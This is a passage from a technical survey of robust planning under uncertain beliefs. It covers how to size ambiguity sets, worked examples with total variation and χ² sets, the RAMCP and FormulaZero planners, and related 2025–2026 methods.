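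A set that can restore any task can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose the two-task agent adds a third task in which the gamble loses 1,000, and good evidence has brought that task's probability down to one in a million. With a total variation set of radius 0.3, the third task lowers the value of the gamble by about 300. A χ² set of size 1 can raise the task's probability only to about 0.001, which lowers the value by about 1. Total variation makes sense when the evidence may be faulty, but a long list of far-fetched tasks can then keep the agent from acting. No set around the belief protects against a task missing from the list.

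Rahimian and Mehrotra give inequalities implying that a χ² set of size $\kappa$ lies inside the KL set of the same size, which lies inside the total variation set of radius $\sqrt{\kappa}$. A policy's guaranteed return over the total variation set therefore also holds over the other two. No χ² or KL set of fixed size contains a given total variation set at every nominal belief, because χ² and KL sets shrink to a point as the agent approaches certainty.

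### What the radius has to achieve

With total variation, the radius affects the agent's decisions in the example as follows. The loss is measured at the true accuracy of 60%.

| Radius $\xi$ | Worst-case value of the gamble after one signal | Choice and loss | Worst-case value after two signals | Choice and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.00 | Gamble, 1.00 | 5.76 | Gamble, 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | Safe, 0 | 3.76 | Gamble, 0 |
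| 0.4 | 0.00 | Safe, 0 | 1.76 | Safe, 0.85 |

With a radius of 0.2, the agent still gambles too early, and with a radius of 0.4, it refuses a gamble worth 3.85. Any radius from just above 0.25 to just below 0.338 leads to the right choice both times. A set can therefore produce good decisions without containing the correct belief, as it does after one signal with a radius of 0.26. With a radius of 0.34, the set contains the correct belief both times, but the agent still refuses the good gamble. Containing the correct belief ensures only that the calculated worst case is not too optimistic.

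Even a radius of 0.3 lowers the agent's expected reward if it was right to trust its signals. If they are 90% accurate, playing safe after one signal lowers the expected reward by 5, while at an accuracy of 60% it raises it by 1. Playing safe after one signal is therefore worthwhile on average only if the designer thinks there is at least a five-in-six chance that the accuracy is 60%. A max-min agent never makes this comparison, so the designer has to make it when setting the radius.

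### Radii from episodes with known tasks

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, requires the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. The policy's worst-case value over the set is then a lower bound on its true expected return with at least the same probability, because the adversary could have picked the true distribution. Guo uses sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes, but the argument holds for sets of any shape.

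Applying the idea to beliefs takes some care, because a record of past episodes may include the actual task but does not include the correct belief. The distance between the agent's belief and certainty about the actual task reflects ordinary uncertainty as well as belief error, so a radius based on it would be too large. For example, after one signal for A, the agent's belief of 0.9 in A is 0.1 away from certainty about the actual task in 60% of cases and 0.9 away in the other 40%. A radius that covered 95% of these distances would have to be 0.9, and the agent would then plan for the worst task.

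In a simulator with known likelihoods, the designer can compute the correct belief at every step and compare it with the agent's. The designer can then record the largest total variation error in each of $n$ held-out episodes and sort these errors from smallest to largest. Split-conformal calibration, which Guo adapts to ambiguity sets, uses the error in position $(n+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up, as the radius. With 99 episodes and $\beta = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest error. If a new episode is exchangeable with the held-out ones (roughly, if it comes from the same source), its largest error lies within the radius with probability at least 90%. The method uses the largest error in each episode because the guarantee for a per-step adversary requires the set to contain the correct belief at every step.

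The 90% coverage is an average over episodes, so it could be close to 100% in easy episodes and much lower in difficult ones. In Guo's experiments on inventory and portfolio problems, calibration could make the sets more reliable but did not consistently shrink the radii or improve decisions. The guarantee also depends on the simulator. If the simulator uses the same incorrect 90% accuracy that the agent assumes, every recorded error is zero, and so is the radius.

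*Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) describes a way to choose the set's size by simulation. The procedure draws candidate distributions from an assumed class, generates many samples from each, and looks for the smallest set that contains the true distribution with the required confidence, whichever candidate is true. In the two-task example, candidate accuracies between 60% and 90% give a radius of 0.3. Extending the range down to 55% raises the radius to 0.39, at which the agent never gambles. The radius therefore depends on which accuracies are considered possible, and this is difficult to judge.

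### Radii from calibration error

The designer can estimate the average error at a given belief from real episodes with known tasks. For a belief of 0.9 in A, the designer collects the cases in which the agent's belief was about 0.9 and counts how often the task was A. In the example, it was A about 60% of the time, a gap of 0.3. With 100 such cases, the 95% margin of error is about 0.10, so a radius that allows for it would be 0.40, at which the agent would never gamble. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 0.03 and the radius is 0.33, which leads to the right choice after one signal and after two.

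Someone who has these data can do better by correcting the belief from 0.9 to the observed 0.6. The set then has to cover only the margin of error, whereas a set around 0.9 needs a radius of at least 0.3 however much data there is. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) formalizes this approach for general forecasts. Its radius is the sum of the error that remains after recalibration and the error from representing the forecast by a finite number of scenarios. Both errors shrink as the data and the number of scenarios grow, so the set does too.

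A calibration guarantee can also define the ambiguity set directly. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider every relation between forecasts and outcomes that is consistent with what the designer has checked, and look for the decision rule with the best worst case. Suppose the designer has checked that the average forecast matches the average outcome within each of several bins. In the worst case, a forecast carries no information beyond its bin, so the robust rule acts on the bin's average.

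A simpler check groups the cases by the action that the forecast recommends. The forecasts are decision calibrated if the average forecast matches the average outcome in each group. Kiyani and colleagues prove that trusting the forecasts is then max-min optimal. Because the payoff is linear in the outcome, the average payoff from trusting the forecasts depends only on the average outcomes in these groups. The check fixes those averages, so the adversary cannot lower the payoff. No other rule has a higher worst-case payoff, because the adversary can also leave the forecasts exactly right, and then no rule does better than trusting them.

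The two-task agent fails this check because, when it gambles after one signal, its forecast for A averages 0.9, but the task is A only 60% of the time. An agent that passed would need no ambiguity set for this decision. The result covers only rules that use the forecast, so an agent can pass while ignoring useful evidence. In a long episode, each "action" is a complete plan, and the number of plans to check grows very quickly. An agent calibrated on one mix of tasks may also be miscalibrated on another.

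Kiyani and colleagues tested a weaker guarantee, that forecast errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts. Standard training on squared error tends to produce this property. In a staffing problem based on bike-rental data, the robust rule averaged 0.463 on ordinary test data, compared with 0.474 for the rule that trusts the forecasts. Under the outcomes that were worst for the trusting rule, the robust rule scored 0.412 and the trusting rule 0.393. Both differences are modest, and they apply to single decisions.

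### Confidence sets and credible sets

If the prior comes from counting past cases, ordinary statistics gives a size for the set. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses the formula

$$r = \frac{\phi''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{M-1,\,1-\beta},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $M$ the number of tasks, and the last factor a quantile of the chi-square distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. A divergence set of size $r$ around the observed frequencies contains the true prior with probability close to $1-\beta$ when $n$ is large. For the clinic that found 40% responders among 100 patients, the 95% χ² set has size 0.038 and runs from about 0.30 to 0.50.

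This set covers the prior before any treatment. If the likelihoods are right, updating each prior in the set separately preserves the guarantee as the agent's belief changes. The formula does not protect against errors in the likelihoods, and protecting against those requires separate data.

Suppose the two-task designer has 100 signals from episodes with known tasks, and 60 of them were correct. Starting from a uniform prior over the accuracy, a 95% credible interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. Each accuracy in this interval implies a belief after two signals for A, and these beliefs range from about 0.50 to 0.83. The max-min agent then refuses the gamble, and would need about 1,700 labeled signals, 60% of them correct, before accepting. The designer could instead average over the possible accuracies, which gives a belief of 0.69 and leads to the right choice even with 100 signals.

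A credible set therefore adds caution to a calculation that already accounts for the uncertain accuracy. The extra caution makes sense if the designer distrusts the prior over accuracies or particularly wants to avoid bad outcomes. The 95% is also a probability under the designer's own model, so the set is not guaranteed to contain the truth in 95% of deployments. A related method, which Rahimian and Mehrotra attribute to Wang and colleagues, avoids a prior by keeping every distribution that makes the observed data sufficiently likely.

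Many designers tune the radius for performance. Xu and colleagues chose the GDR-MDP's settings by grid search, which gave a radius of 0.4 in the lunar lander and 0.2 in their other two environments. A radius chosen this way may work well for the kind of noise used in tuning, but the resulting ambiguity set is not guaranteed to contain the correct belief.

### Beliefs over groups or over tasks

With tasks in groups, the designer can let the adversary change the belief over groups or the belief over tasks. The theorem of Xu and colleagues mentioned earlier compares the two at the same radius. With $V_z(\pi)$ again the return of policy $\pi$ in group $z$, it states that for every policy,

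$$\min_{\hat b(z)} \sum_z \hat b(z)\,V_z(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{\hat b(m)} \sum_m \hat b(m)\,V_m(\pi),$$

where both minima are over sets of radius $\xi$. A second theorem extends this inequality, and the similar ones for the worst group and the worst task, to the optimal value under each adversary.

Their bandit example has the same probabilities as the gene example: 0.5 for each of two groups, and a weight for task $m_0$ of 0.8 in group $z_0$ and 0 in $z_1$. A gamble pays 22 in $m_0$ and nothing in $m_1$, and the alternative is a sure 5. The nominal probability of $m_0$ is 0.4, so the gamble is worth 8.8 on average. With $\xi = 0.2$, the results are:

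| Adversary | Lowest probability of $m_0$ | Worst-case value of the gamble | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the task belief | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 4.40 | Sure 5 |
| Changes the group belief | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 5.28 | Gamble |
| Picks the worst group or task | 0 | 0 | Sure 5 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the group structure leads to less conservative policies with higher optimal values. The calculated values are higher, but each assumes a different adversary. In the actual environment, the gamble has the same expected return whichever ambiguity set the designer used to choose it. It is the better choice if the correct probability of $m_0$ is above 5/22, or about 0.227. The group-level agent earns 3.8 more than the task-level agent if that probability is the nominal 0.4, but 0.6 less if it is 0.2.

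The same radius represents different amounts of doubt at the two levels. Moving 0.2 of probability from $z_0$ to $z_1$ changes the probability of $m_0$ by only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A task-level agent with a radius of 0.16 would calculate the same worst case, 5.28, and take the gamble too. A fairer comparison would give both sets the same probability of containing the correct belief. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) does this for two set shapes by drawing repeated samples from a reference distribution, measuring each sample's distance from it, and setting both radii at the same confidence level.

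### Errors inside the groups

The guarantee of 5.28 depends on the weight of 0.8 being exact. If the true weight is 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 22 = 3.3 at the worst group belief. Even if the weight can be no lower than 0.75, the worst case is 4.95, and the agent should take the sure 5.

A designer could follow Jo and colleagues by adding a second ambiguity set inside each group, letting the adversary change the group's weights by a total variation distance of up to $\eta$. For a fixed policy, this lowers the worst-case value by at most $\eta$ times the largest spread of returns within a group. The group-level set alone is therefore reasonable when tasks in the same group have similar returns under the policies the agent might choose. In the bandit, the gamble's returns within $z_0$ differ by 22, so its value depends heavily on the weights.

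Having fewer groups than tasks makes the top level easier to estimate. With 100 labeled episodes, the formula for a 95% χ² set gives a size of 0.30 for 20 tasks and 0.08 for four groups. But the designer still needs the weights inside the groups, and if these are estimated from the same 100 episodes, much of the advantage disappears. The advantage remains when the weights come from a better source, such as the manufacturer's records of how many machines of each type it sold.

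### The distance in the theorem

The theorem's comparison of groups with tasks also depends on how distance is defined. Xu and colleagues print a definition, kept in the 2023 conference version, that limits only how much each individual probability can change. With more than two groups, this definition allows ambiguity sets for which the theorem fails.

Suppose there are four groups, each with probability 0.25. Two contain only task $m_0$ and two contain only $m_1$. If the adversary can change each group's probability by at most $\xi = 0.1$, it can lower each $m_0$ group to 0.15 and raise each $m_1$ group to 0.35. This lowers the probability of $m_0$ from 0.5 to 0.3. An adversary that changes the task belief directly, under the same limit, can lower it only to 0.4. For a policy that earns 10 in $m_0$ and nothing in $m_1$, the worst-case return is 3 at the group level and 4 at the task level,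 the opposite of what the theorem states.

The proof goes wrong where it treats the sum of the increases in group probability as the distance and says that this is at most $\xi$. That sum is the true total variation distance, which is 0.2 in the example. If the definition uses true total variation throughout, the theorem holds. Converting a group belief to a task belief applies the same weights to both distributions, and this cannot increase the distance between them:

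$$\tfrac12 \sum_m \Bigl|\sum_z \mu_z(m)\bigl(\hat b(z) - b(z)\bigr)\Bigr| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_z |\hat b(z) - b(z)| \sum_m \mu_z(m) \;=\; d_{TV}(\hat b, b).$$

The last step holds because the weights in each group add up to 1. It is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which passing two distributions through the same random process cannot make them easier to tell apart. Every group belief within $\xi$ therefore leads to a task belief within $\xi$, and the minimum over this smaller collection cannot be lower than the minimum over all task beliefs within $\xi$.

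The definition also affects how far the adversary can shift the belief for a given radius. Suppose the belief is 1/6 in each of the six groups in Xu and colleagues' simulated cheetah, and the radius is 0.2. Under the printed definition, the adversary can move all the probability from three groups to the other three, a total variation distance of 0.5.

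## Planning online against the worst-case belief

Once the designer has chosen an ambiguity set, the agent must find the policy that earns the most under the worst belief in that set. An online planner does this during the task, for the current state and belief, rather than for every situation in advance. The tree search of Dam and colleagues plans online but guards against wrong transition probabilities. Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP), by Sharma and colleagues, and FormulaZero, by Sinha and colleagues, guard against a wrong belief. RAMCP plans several steps ahead and accounts for what the agent will learn along the way, which requires a lot of simulation. FormulaZero steers a racing car and has a tenth of a second for each decision, so it has to simplify its planning.

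### How RAMCP searches

RAMCP treats planning as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks one belief for the whole episode. The adversary's belief $\hat b$ starts at the nominal belief $b$. The algorithm builds a tree of possible sequences of actions and outcomes, and repeats these steps:

1. Simulate each of the $M$ tasks from the present state, trying every action at every step and drawing one random outcome for each.
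2. Add the results to the tree, giving those from task $m$ a weight of $M\,\hat b(m)$.
3. Note what the actions that currently look best in the tree earned in each task, and update a running average $\hat V(m)$ of these returns.
4. Recalculate the value of each action, working back from the ends of the branches.
5. Find the belief in the ambiguity set that gives the lowest average of the $\hat V(m)$, and use it as $\hat b$ in the next round.

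The last step is a linear program, meaning it minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. Sharma and colleagues use the CVaR set, which requires $\hat b(m) \le b(m)/\alpha$. A total variation set also has linear constraints, so the same method would work there.

The search simulates every task equally often, even those the adversary currently gives zero probability, because the adversary's next choice depends on the policy's return in every task. The search then weights the results as if it had drawn the tasks from the adversary's belief. For example, if that belief gives two tasks probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their results get weights of 0.4 and 1.6.

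The weights also implement Bayes' rule, so the search never has to compute a posterior separately. Suppose the adversary gives two tasks equal probability, and some outcome has probability 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. After many rounds, about 80% of the weight on that branch comes from the first task, which is the correct posterior. The search also needs only one tree, whereas a more direct method would solve a new Bayes-adaptive problem for every belief the adversary tries.

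### Why both players have to average

The bandit problem of Sharma and colleagues has two tasks, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent pulls an arm twice. Arm 1 gives a reward of −0.1 in task 1 and 0 in task 2. Arm 2 gives 0.5 in task 1 and −0.5 in task 2. One pull of either arm 1 or arm 2 therefore reveals the task. In task 1, arm 3 gives 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are swapped in task 2. Arm 4 is the same as arm 3 but with the tasks swapped. An agent that knows the task can therefore get an average reward of 0.6 from its second pull, by choosing arm 3 in task 1 or arm 4 in task 2.

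With $\alpha = 0.25$, the adversary can choose any belief, including certainty about either task. Suppose each player responded only to the other's latest choice. If the adversary made task 1 certain, the agent would pull arm 3 twice, earning 1.2 on average in task 1 and −1.2 in task 2. The adversary would then make task 2 certain, the agent would switch to arm 4, and the cycle would repeat forever. The agent would never try arm 1 or arm 2 to identify the task, because it would always be responding to a belief under which the task was already known.

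Averaging only the agent's policies would not solve this, since an equal mixture of "arm 3 twice" and "arm 4 twice" earns 0 in both tasks. RAMCP therefore has each player respond to the average of the other's past choices, a process known as fictitious play. The running totals provide both averages with almost no extra computation. The tree's accumulated weights reflect the adversary's average belief, and $\hat V(m)$ is the return of the agent's average policy. Sharma and colleagues' plots for $\alpha = 0.25$ show the adversary's latest belief jumping back and forth while its average settles.

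The published probabilities are simple enough that one can work out where it should settle. In the table, the agent always uses the right arm for its second pull once it knows the task.

| Policy | Return in task 1 | Return in task 2 | Average at the prior of 0.6 | Average if 0.2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 first | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Arm 1 first | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
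| Arm 1 first with probability 10/11, otherwise arm 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The least favourable belief in task 1 is 0.45, at which starting with arm 1 and starting with arm 2 are equally good. The robust policy mixes them, which loses 0.15 if the prior is right and gains 0.25 if the correct probability is 0.2. The same mixture is optimal for every $\alpha$ below about 0.73, and starting with arm 2 is optimal for every $\alpha$ above it.

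An agent that ignored the result of the first pull could not guarantee a total above 0 here. Sharma and colleagues also tested a policy of this kind, which was robust but had no memory, and it consistently did worse.

RAMCP-F, the version described above, provably converges to an optimal robust policy as the number of rounds grows, but it must recalculate the values across the whole tree in every round. A faster version, RAMCP-I, updates each value only when a simulation passes through it, so the stored values mix results weighted by the adversary's earlier beliefs with newer ones. The usual convergence proofs don't cover this case because they assume a fixed distribution over tasks, and RAMCP-I has no proof of its own. On the bandit, its results matched those of RAMCP-F.

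### The patient problem

The larger experiment used RAMCP-I, the version without a proof. A patient's health is a number from 0 (death) to 19 (full health) and starts at 3. At each of four steps, the agent chooses one of three treatments. Each treatment changes the patient's health by between −3 and 3, so a single wrong choice can be fatal. The reward after each step is the patient's health divided by 20, with a penalty of 2 for death.

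Sharma and colleagues generated 15 possible response profiles at random. In each profile, every treatment has one change in health that is much more likely than the others. The prior gives the first profile a probability of 0.25 and each of the other 14 a probability of 0.0536. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the adversary has to spread its belief over at least eight profiles. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it can put all of its belief on the first profile, or spread it over any four of the others.

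The experiment used 500 searches for each $\alpha$, with 12,500 rounds per search, and measured the average reward as the true distribution of profiles moved adversarially away from the prior. Ordinary Bayesian planning ($\alpha = 1$) did best when the prior was right, but its reward fell quickly as the prior became less accurate. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the reward depended much less on the distribution but was lower under the correct prior. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the policy earned most of ordinary planning's reward under the correct prior and was more robust.

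Another common way to make an agent cautious is to apply an exponential function to its rewards and then use an ordinary planner. In this problem, the resulting policies were somewhat less sensitive to the prior but earned less under every distribution tested. This method also penalizes bad luck within a profile, so it cannot address only the doubt about which profile is correct.

The experiment directly tests the effect of a wrong prior, since the true distribution differed from the one used in planning. But the agent knew each profile's transition probabilities exactly, and the true profile was always on its list. The results come from one randomly generated set of profiles, so a different $\alpha$ could give the best compromise in another problem.

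The planning horizon is short because the search tries every sequence of actions. With three treatments and four steps, it simulates 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 transitions per profile in each round, or 22.5 million over the 15 profiles and 12,500 rounds. Eight steps would require 82 times as many. Ordinary tree search saves time by concentrating on promising actions, but in RAMCP the adversary keeps changing which actions are promising. Sharma and colleagues leave combining RAMCP with such a search to future work.

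On a longer task, the agent would have to repeat the search along the way, and it might then abandon its earlier plan, as any max-min agent might when it reconsiders.

### Racing against an unknown driver

In FormulaZero, the unknown task is the opponent's driving style. Sinha and colleagues first build a list of possible styles by having simulated cars race against copies of themselves. A style consists of weights on features such as speed, curvature and distance from the other car, together with a neural network that proposes where to go next. The procedure favors styles that are both fast and varied. It produces 160 styles, from which the researchers draw ten prototypes. One run takes 20 hours on a server with 88 processor cores, but it happens before the race.

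During the race, the car generates possible trajectories and discards any that would lead to a collision. For each remaining trajectory, it estimates the cost $c_i$ of following it if the opponent drives like prototype $i$. It then computes each trajectory's worst average cost over a χ² set around its belief and picks the trajectory with the lowest.

Suppose four prototypes are equally likely. Overtaking costs 1, 2, 3 or 6 depending on the prototype, and staying behind always costs 3.5. Overtaking has the lower average cost, at 3, but its worst average cost over a χ² set of size $\kappa = 0.25$ is 3.94, so the car stays behind. If the belief in the first prototype then rises to 0.85, with 0.05 for each of the others, the worst average cost of overtaking falls to 1.98 and the car overtakes.

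### Finding the worst belief with one number

Searching directly for the worst belief over many prototypes would mean adjusting many probabilities at once. FormulaZero instead adjusts a single number $\lambda$, the price that the adversary pays for moving away from the nominal belief. For $N$ equally weighted prototypes with average cost $\bar c$, the adversary's best response to a given price is

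$$q_i = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{c_i - \bar c}{\lambda},$$

as long as none of these values is negative. (If some are, the algorithm sets them to zero and adjusts the rest.) The size of the resulting move is $N \sum_i (q_i - 1/N)^2$, and it has to equal $\kappa$.

In the overtaking example, the belief moves by 0.56 with a penalty of 10, which is more than the permitted 0.25, and by only 0.14 with a penalty of 20. The algorithm tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval that must contain the answer, and repeats until it reaches a penalty of about 15, where the worst belief is (0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.45). This search solves the dual form of the problem, and each halving takes time proportional to the number of prototypes.

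Estimating the costs takes longer than this search, because each estimate requires predicting how the opponent would drive. The car therefore draws eight prototypes at random from its belief, with repeats allowed, and gives each draw a nominal weight of 1/8. Eight draws from an even belief over ten prototypes include 5.7 different ones on average. As the belief becomes more concentrated, repeats become more common and the calculation gets faster.

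Sinha and colleagues prove that the error from sampling shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of draws. The bound is too loose to be useful at $N = 8$, because with $\kappa = 1.6$ and costs between −1 and 1, it allows an error of more than 20, although no error can exceed 2. Only the experiments therefore support using eight draws.

### Updating the belief without Bayes' rule

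The car also lacks the time to compare the opponent's behavior with every prototype, as Bayes' rule requires. It does so only for the prototypes it has drawn. Each of these receives a loss $L_i$ between 0 and 1, which is low if the prototype would probably have produced the opponent's recent movements. If prototype $i$ appears $n_i$ times among the eight draws, the new belief is

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{-\eta \gamma_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \gamma_j}}, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{n_i}{8}\,\frac{L_i}{w_i},$$

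where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. A prototype with a low $w_i$ rarely appears among the draws, and dividing by $w_i$ makes up for this, so that $\gamma_i$ equals $L_i$ on average. The method is a variant of EXP3, an algorithm for bandit problems.

If the car could evaluate every prototype, the update would multiply each prototype's belief by its likelihood raised to a fixed power, a version of Bayes' rule that gives more or less weight to the evidence. Evaluating only a sample of them adds random noise to the belief. The beliefs are useful as scores, but a value of 0.9 does not mean that the opponent matches that prototype 90% of the time. The size of the χ² set therefore has to be tuned, and the probability that the set contains the correct belief is unknown.

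The update has an upper bound on regret, the loss accumulated beyond that of the best-fitting prototype. Over 150 steps with ten prototypes, the expected regret is at most about 38 with eight draws per step and 83 with one.

### What robustness cost and what adaptation recovered

Sinha and colleagues tested six sizes of ambiguity set in simulation. For each size, the car ran 40 two-lap races against each of the ten prototypes, with half of the races starting on the inside of the track. They then repeated the races with the belief update switched on. The opponents did not adapt in either set of races.

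The measure of caution is the time the cars would take to collide if both kept their present velocities, calculated at each moment. A reading below half a second counts as a near-collision. The second column below, calculated from the definition of the set, gives the largest weight the adversary can put on any one of the eight draws.

| Size $\kappa$ | Largest weight on one draw | Near-collision readings, no adaptation | Win rate, no adaptation | Win rate, with adaptation |
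|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.15 | 7.86% | 0.593 | 0.588 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 6.46% | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| 1.6 | 0.54 | 4.75% | 0.538 | 0.588 |
| 3.2 | 0.72 | 5.41% | 0.503 | 0.573 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 5.50% | 0.513 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 1 | 5.76% | 0.498 | 0.590 |

Without adaptation, a larger set at first made the car more careful, and near-collision readings fell from 7.86% to 4.75% of the total. They then rose to 5.76%, but this rise may be chance, since the standard errors are between 0.65 and 0.9 percentage points. The win rate fell by almost 0.1, to 0.498 at the largest size. With adaptation, it was about 0.59 at every size. The difference at the largest size, 0.590 compared with 0.498, would be very unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.00024$).

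The recovery depends on the sampling. Once $\kappa$ reaches 7, the set contains every distribution over the eight draws, so at the largest size the car plans for the worst opponent it has drawn, however improbable. Learning can then change the plan only by changing the draws. When the car's belief in one prototype reaches 0.9, all eight draws are that prototype 43% of the time. The worst-case cost is then the cost against that prototype, so the car drives as aggressively as one without robustness. With a χ² set around the full belief, the car would adapt far more slowly, since at $\kappa = 8$ the set would still allow a prototype's probability to rise from 0.1 to 0.95.

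The agent is therefore protected against less likely opponents at some decisions and not at others. This may be acceptable in a race, where the car samples again a tenth of a second later, but it would be riskier for a decision that the agent cannot reverse.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that robust planning with adaptation can match the performance of ordinary planning without sacrificing safety. The win rates support the claim about performance, but the near-collision readings come from races without adaptation, and adaptation makes the car more aggressive. The win rate partly reflects safety because a crash counts as a loss, but the published results do not show how many near-collisions the adaptive car had.

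### Opponents missing from the list

Two more opponents matched none of the prototypes. The first predicted the other car's path and planned a route around it. The second used reinforcement learning to switch between lanes, with a safety rule that overrode dangerous choices. The car raced each of them 180 times per setting, again in simulation.

| Opponent | Size $\kappa$ | Win rate, no adaptation | Win rate, with adaptation |
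|---|---|---|---|
| Path planner | 0.008 | 0.633 | 0.683 |
| Path planner | 8 | 0.483 | 0.717 |
| Lane switcher | 0.008 | 0.494 | 0.589 |
| Lane switcher | 8 | 0.572 | 0.739 |

Robustness itself seems to help here. Among the adaptive cars, the robust one beat the lane switcher in 73.9% of races, while the almost non-robust one did so in 58.9%, a gap of about three standard errors. Against the path planner, the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. A trajectory that works against several different prototypes may also work against an unfamiliar driver. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and note that it needs testing on more opponents.

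The trials on real one-tenth-scale cars used a single pair of driving styles and tested whether the car could identify its opponent. This took about 150 observations, or 15 seconds, in simulation and roughly four times as many observations on the real cars. At the same observation rate, that is about a minute, or more than two laps at the simulated lap time of about 23 seconds. The real cars had to estimate their own positions, and glass and metal surfaces disturbed their laser sensors. An agent that takes this long to learn may lose performance to robust planning for most of an episode before adaptation can make up the loss.

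FormulaZero also learns about the opponent only passively. It evaluates each trajectory with its belief held fixed, so the car never gives up progress to find out how its opponent drives. RAMCP can plan to give up immediate reward for information, as the choice of arm 1 in the bandit shows.

### Finite lists and computing time

Both systems need a finite list of tasks. RAMCP simulates every task in every round, and its linear program has one variable per task, so it does not extend directly to a continuous range of tasks, as Sharma and colleagues note. A designer can replace the range with a few representative tasks, but the adversary can then choose only among those.

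Rigter and colleagues allow continuous priors in their method for optimizing the CVaR of the total return. Their search tree includes moves for the adversary, which can distort the probabilities of the next outcomes in infinitely many ways. The algorithm starts with a few distortions and chooses promising new ones with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The limits on the adversary depend on the current probabilities of the outcomes, so the algorithm has to compute the agent's posterior at every point in the tree. It therefore works only with priors that are easy to update. RAMCP avoids computing the posterior at every point because its adversary acts only once, at the start.

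In their experiments, robust planning took longer than ordinary planning. In the betting game described earlier, planning took 13.5 seconds per episode for the ordinary average and 78.9 seconds for $\alpha = 0.2$. An alternative based on value iteration took 8,620 seconds. In the route-planning problem, the ordinary planner took 74 seconds and the robust one took 205. These times would suit a planner that has time to compute between decisions, but they are far longer than the tenth of a second available to the racing car.

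### Successors from 2025 and 2026

AB-HSVI, an algorithm by Bovy and colleagues, is the closest to RAMCP in how it treats belief, but it computes a complete policy before the task begins. It stores the returns of many policies as linear functions of the initial belief and uses a linear program to find the belief at which the best return among them is lowest. It then searches from that belief for better policies, adds them to the stored ones, and solves the program again. It stops when its upper and lower bounds on the value at the worst belief are close enough.

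The dual of the linear program gives the probabilities with which the agent should mix the stored policies. In RAMCP's bandit, it would return 10/11 and 1/11 without averaging over many rounds. The algorithm lets the adversary choose any distribution over the listed environments, so it has no nominal belief or radius, though one could add a total variation limit to the same program.

The time needed to compute a robust solution rises steeply with the number of environments. Bovy and colleagues tested problems in which a rover on a 3×3 grid has to find the one valuable rock. Computing the robust solution took 2.1 times the total time for solving each environment separately when there were two environments, 17.7 times with three and 65.1 times with four. They regard online planning as one of the critical next steps.

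Two related papers also assume that the environment is one of a finite list and does not change. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) seeks limited-memory controllers that perform well in the worst of many models, without using a prior. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies tasks of fixed length, because no algorithm can solve every POMDP over an infinite horizon.

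*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) describes a planner for surveillance aircraft in which adaptation plays a role similar to its role in FormulaZero. The aircraft starts with a list of possible threat types for each location and plans for the worst of them. As observations come in, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and removes types that have become implausible. In simulations, it earned higher rewards and was exposed to threats less often than both a planner with no robustness and one whose list never shrank.

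This method uses the belief only to decide which types stay on the list. A type that barely stays on the list can get as much weight as the most probable one, whereas RAMCP limits a type's weight based on its nominal probability. The guarantee on expected performance holds only while the true types remain on the list, so the aircraft loses that guarantee if an error in the likelihoods removes one of them.

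Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, put a total variation set around predictions of what nearby drivers will do next. They train the policy in advance, using the worst prediction in the set to calculate future value. In simulated traffic, they report better safety and comfort with no loss of efficiency. The hidden quantity is each driver's next action, which can change at every step, so the method assumes a per-step adversary.

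The radius is the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, with nearer cars counting for more. With natural logarithms, a prediction that gives five possible actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 1.24. This is above 1, so the set contains every possible prediction. A prediction that gives one action a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly has a radius of only 0.07. The method of Cheng and colleagues is therefore most cautious when the predictions are spread out, and it offers little protection when the predictor gives a high probability to the wrong action.

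## Training a robust policy in advance and testing it

An online robust planner must repeat its search at every decision. Xu and colleagues instead do most of the computing beforehand, by training a neural network whose inputs are the state and the agent's belief over task groups. Once deployed, the agent only has to update its belief and run the network. Their method has three versions, GDR-DQN, GDR-SAC and GDR-PPO, each built on a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. None of them computes exactly what the max-min objective requires, so the experiments matter more than the theorems for judging whether the policies are robust.

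### From episodes to training targets

At each step of a training episode, the program stores the state, belief, action, reward, next state and next belief. All the stored beliefs are nominal, and the adversary acts only when the network trains on them.

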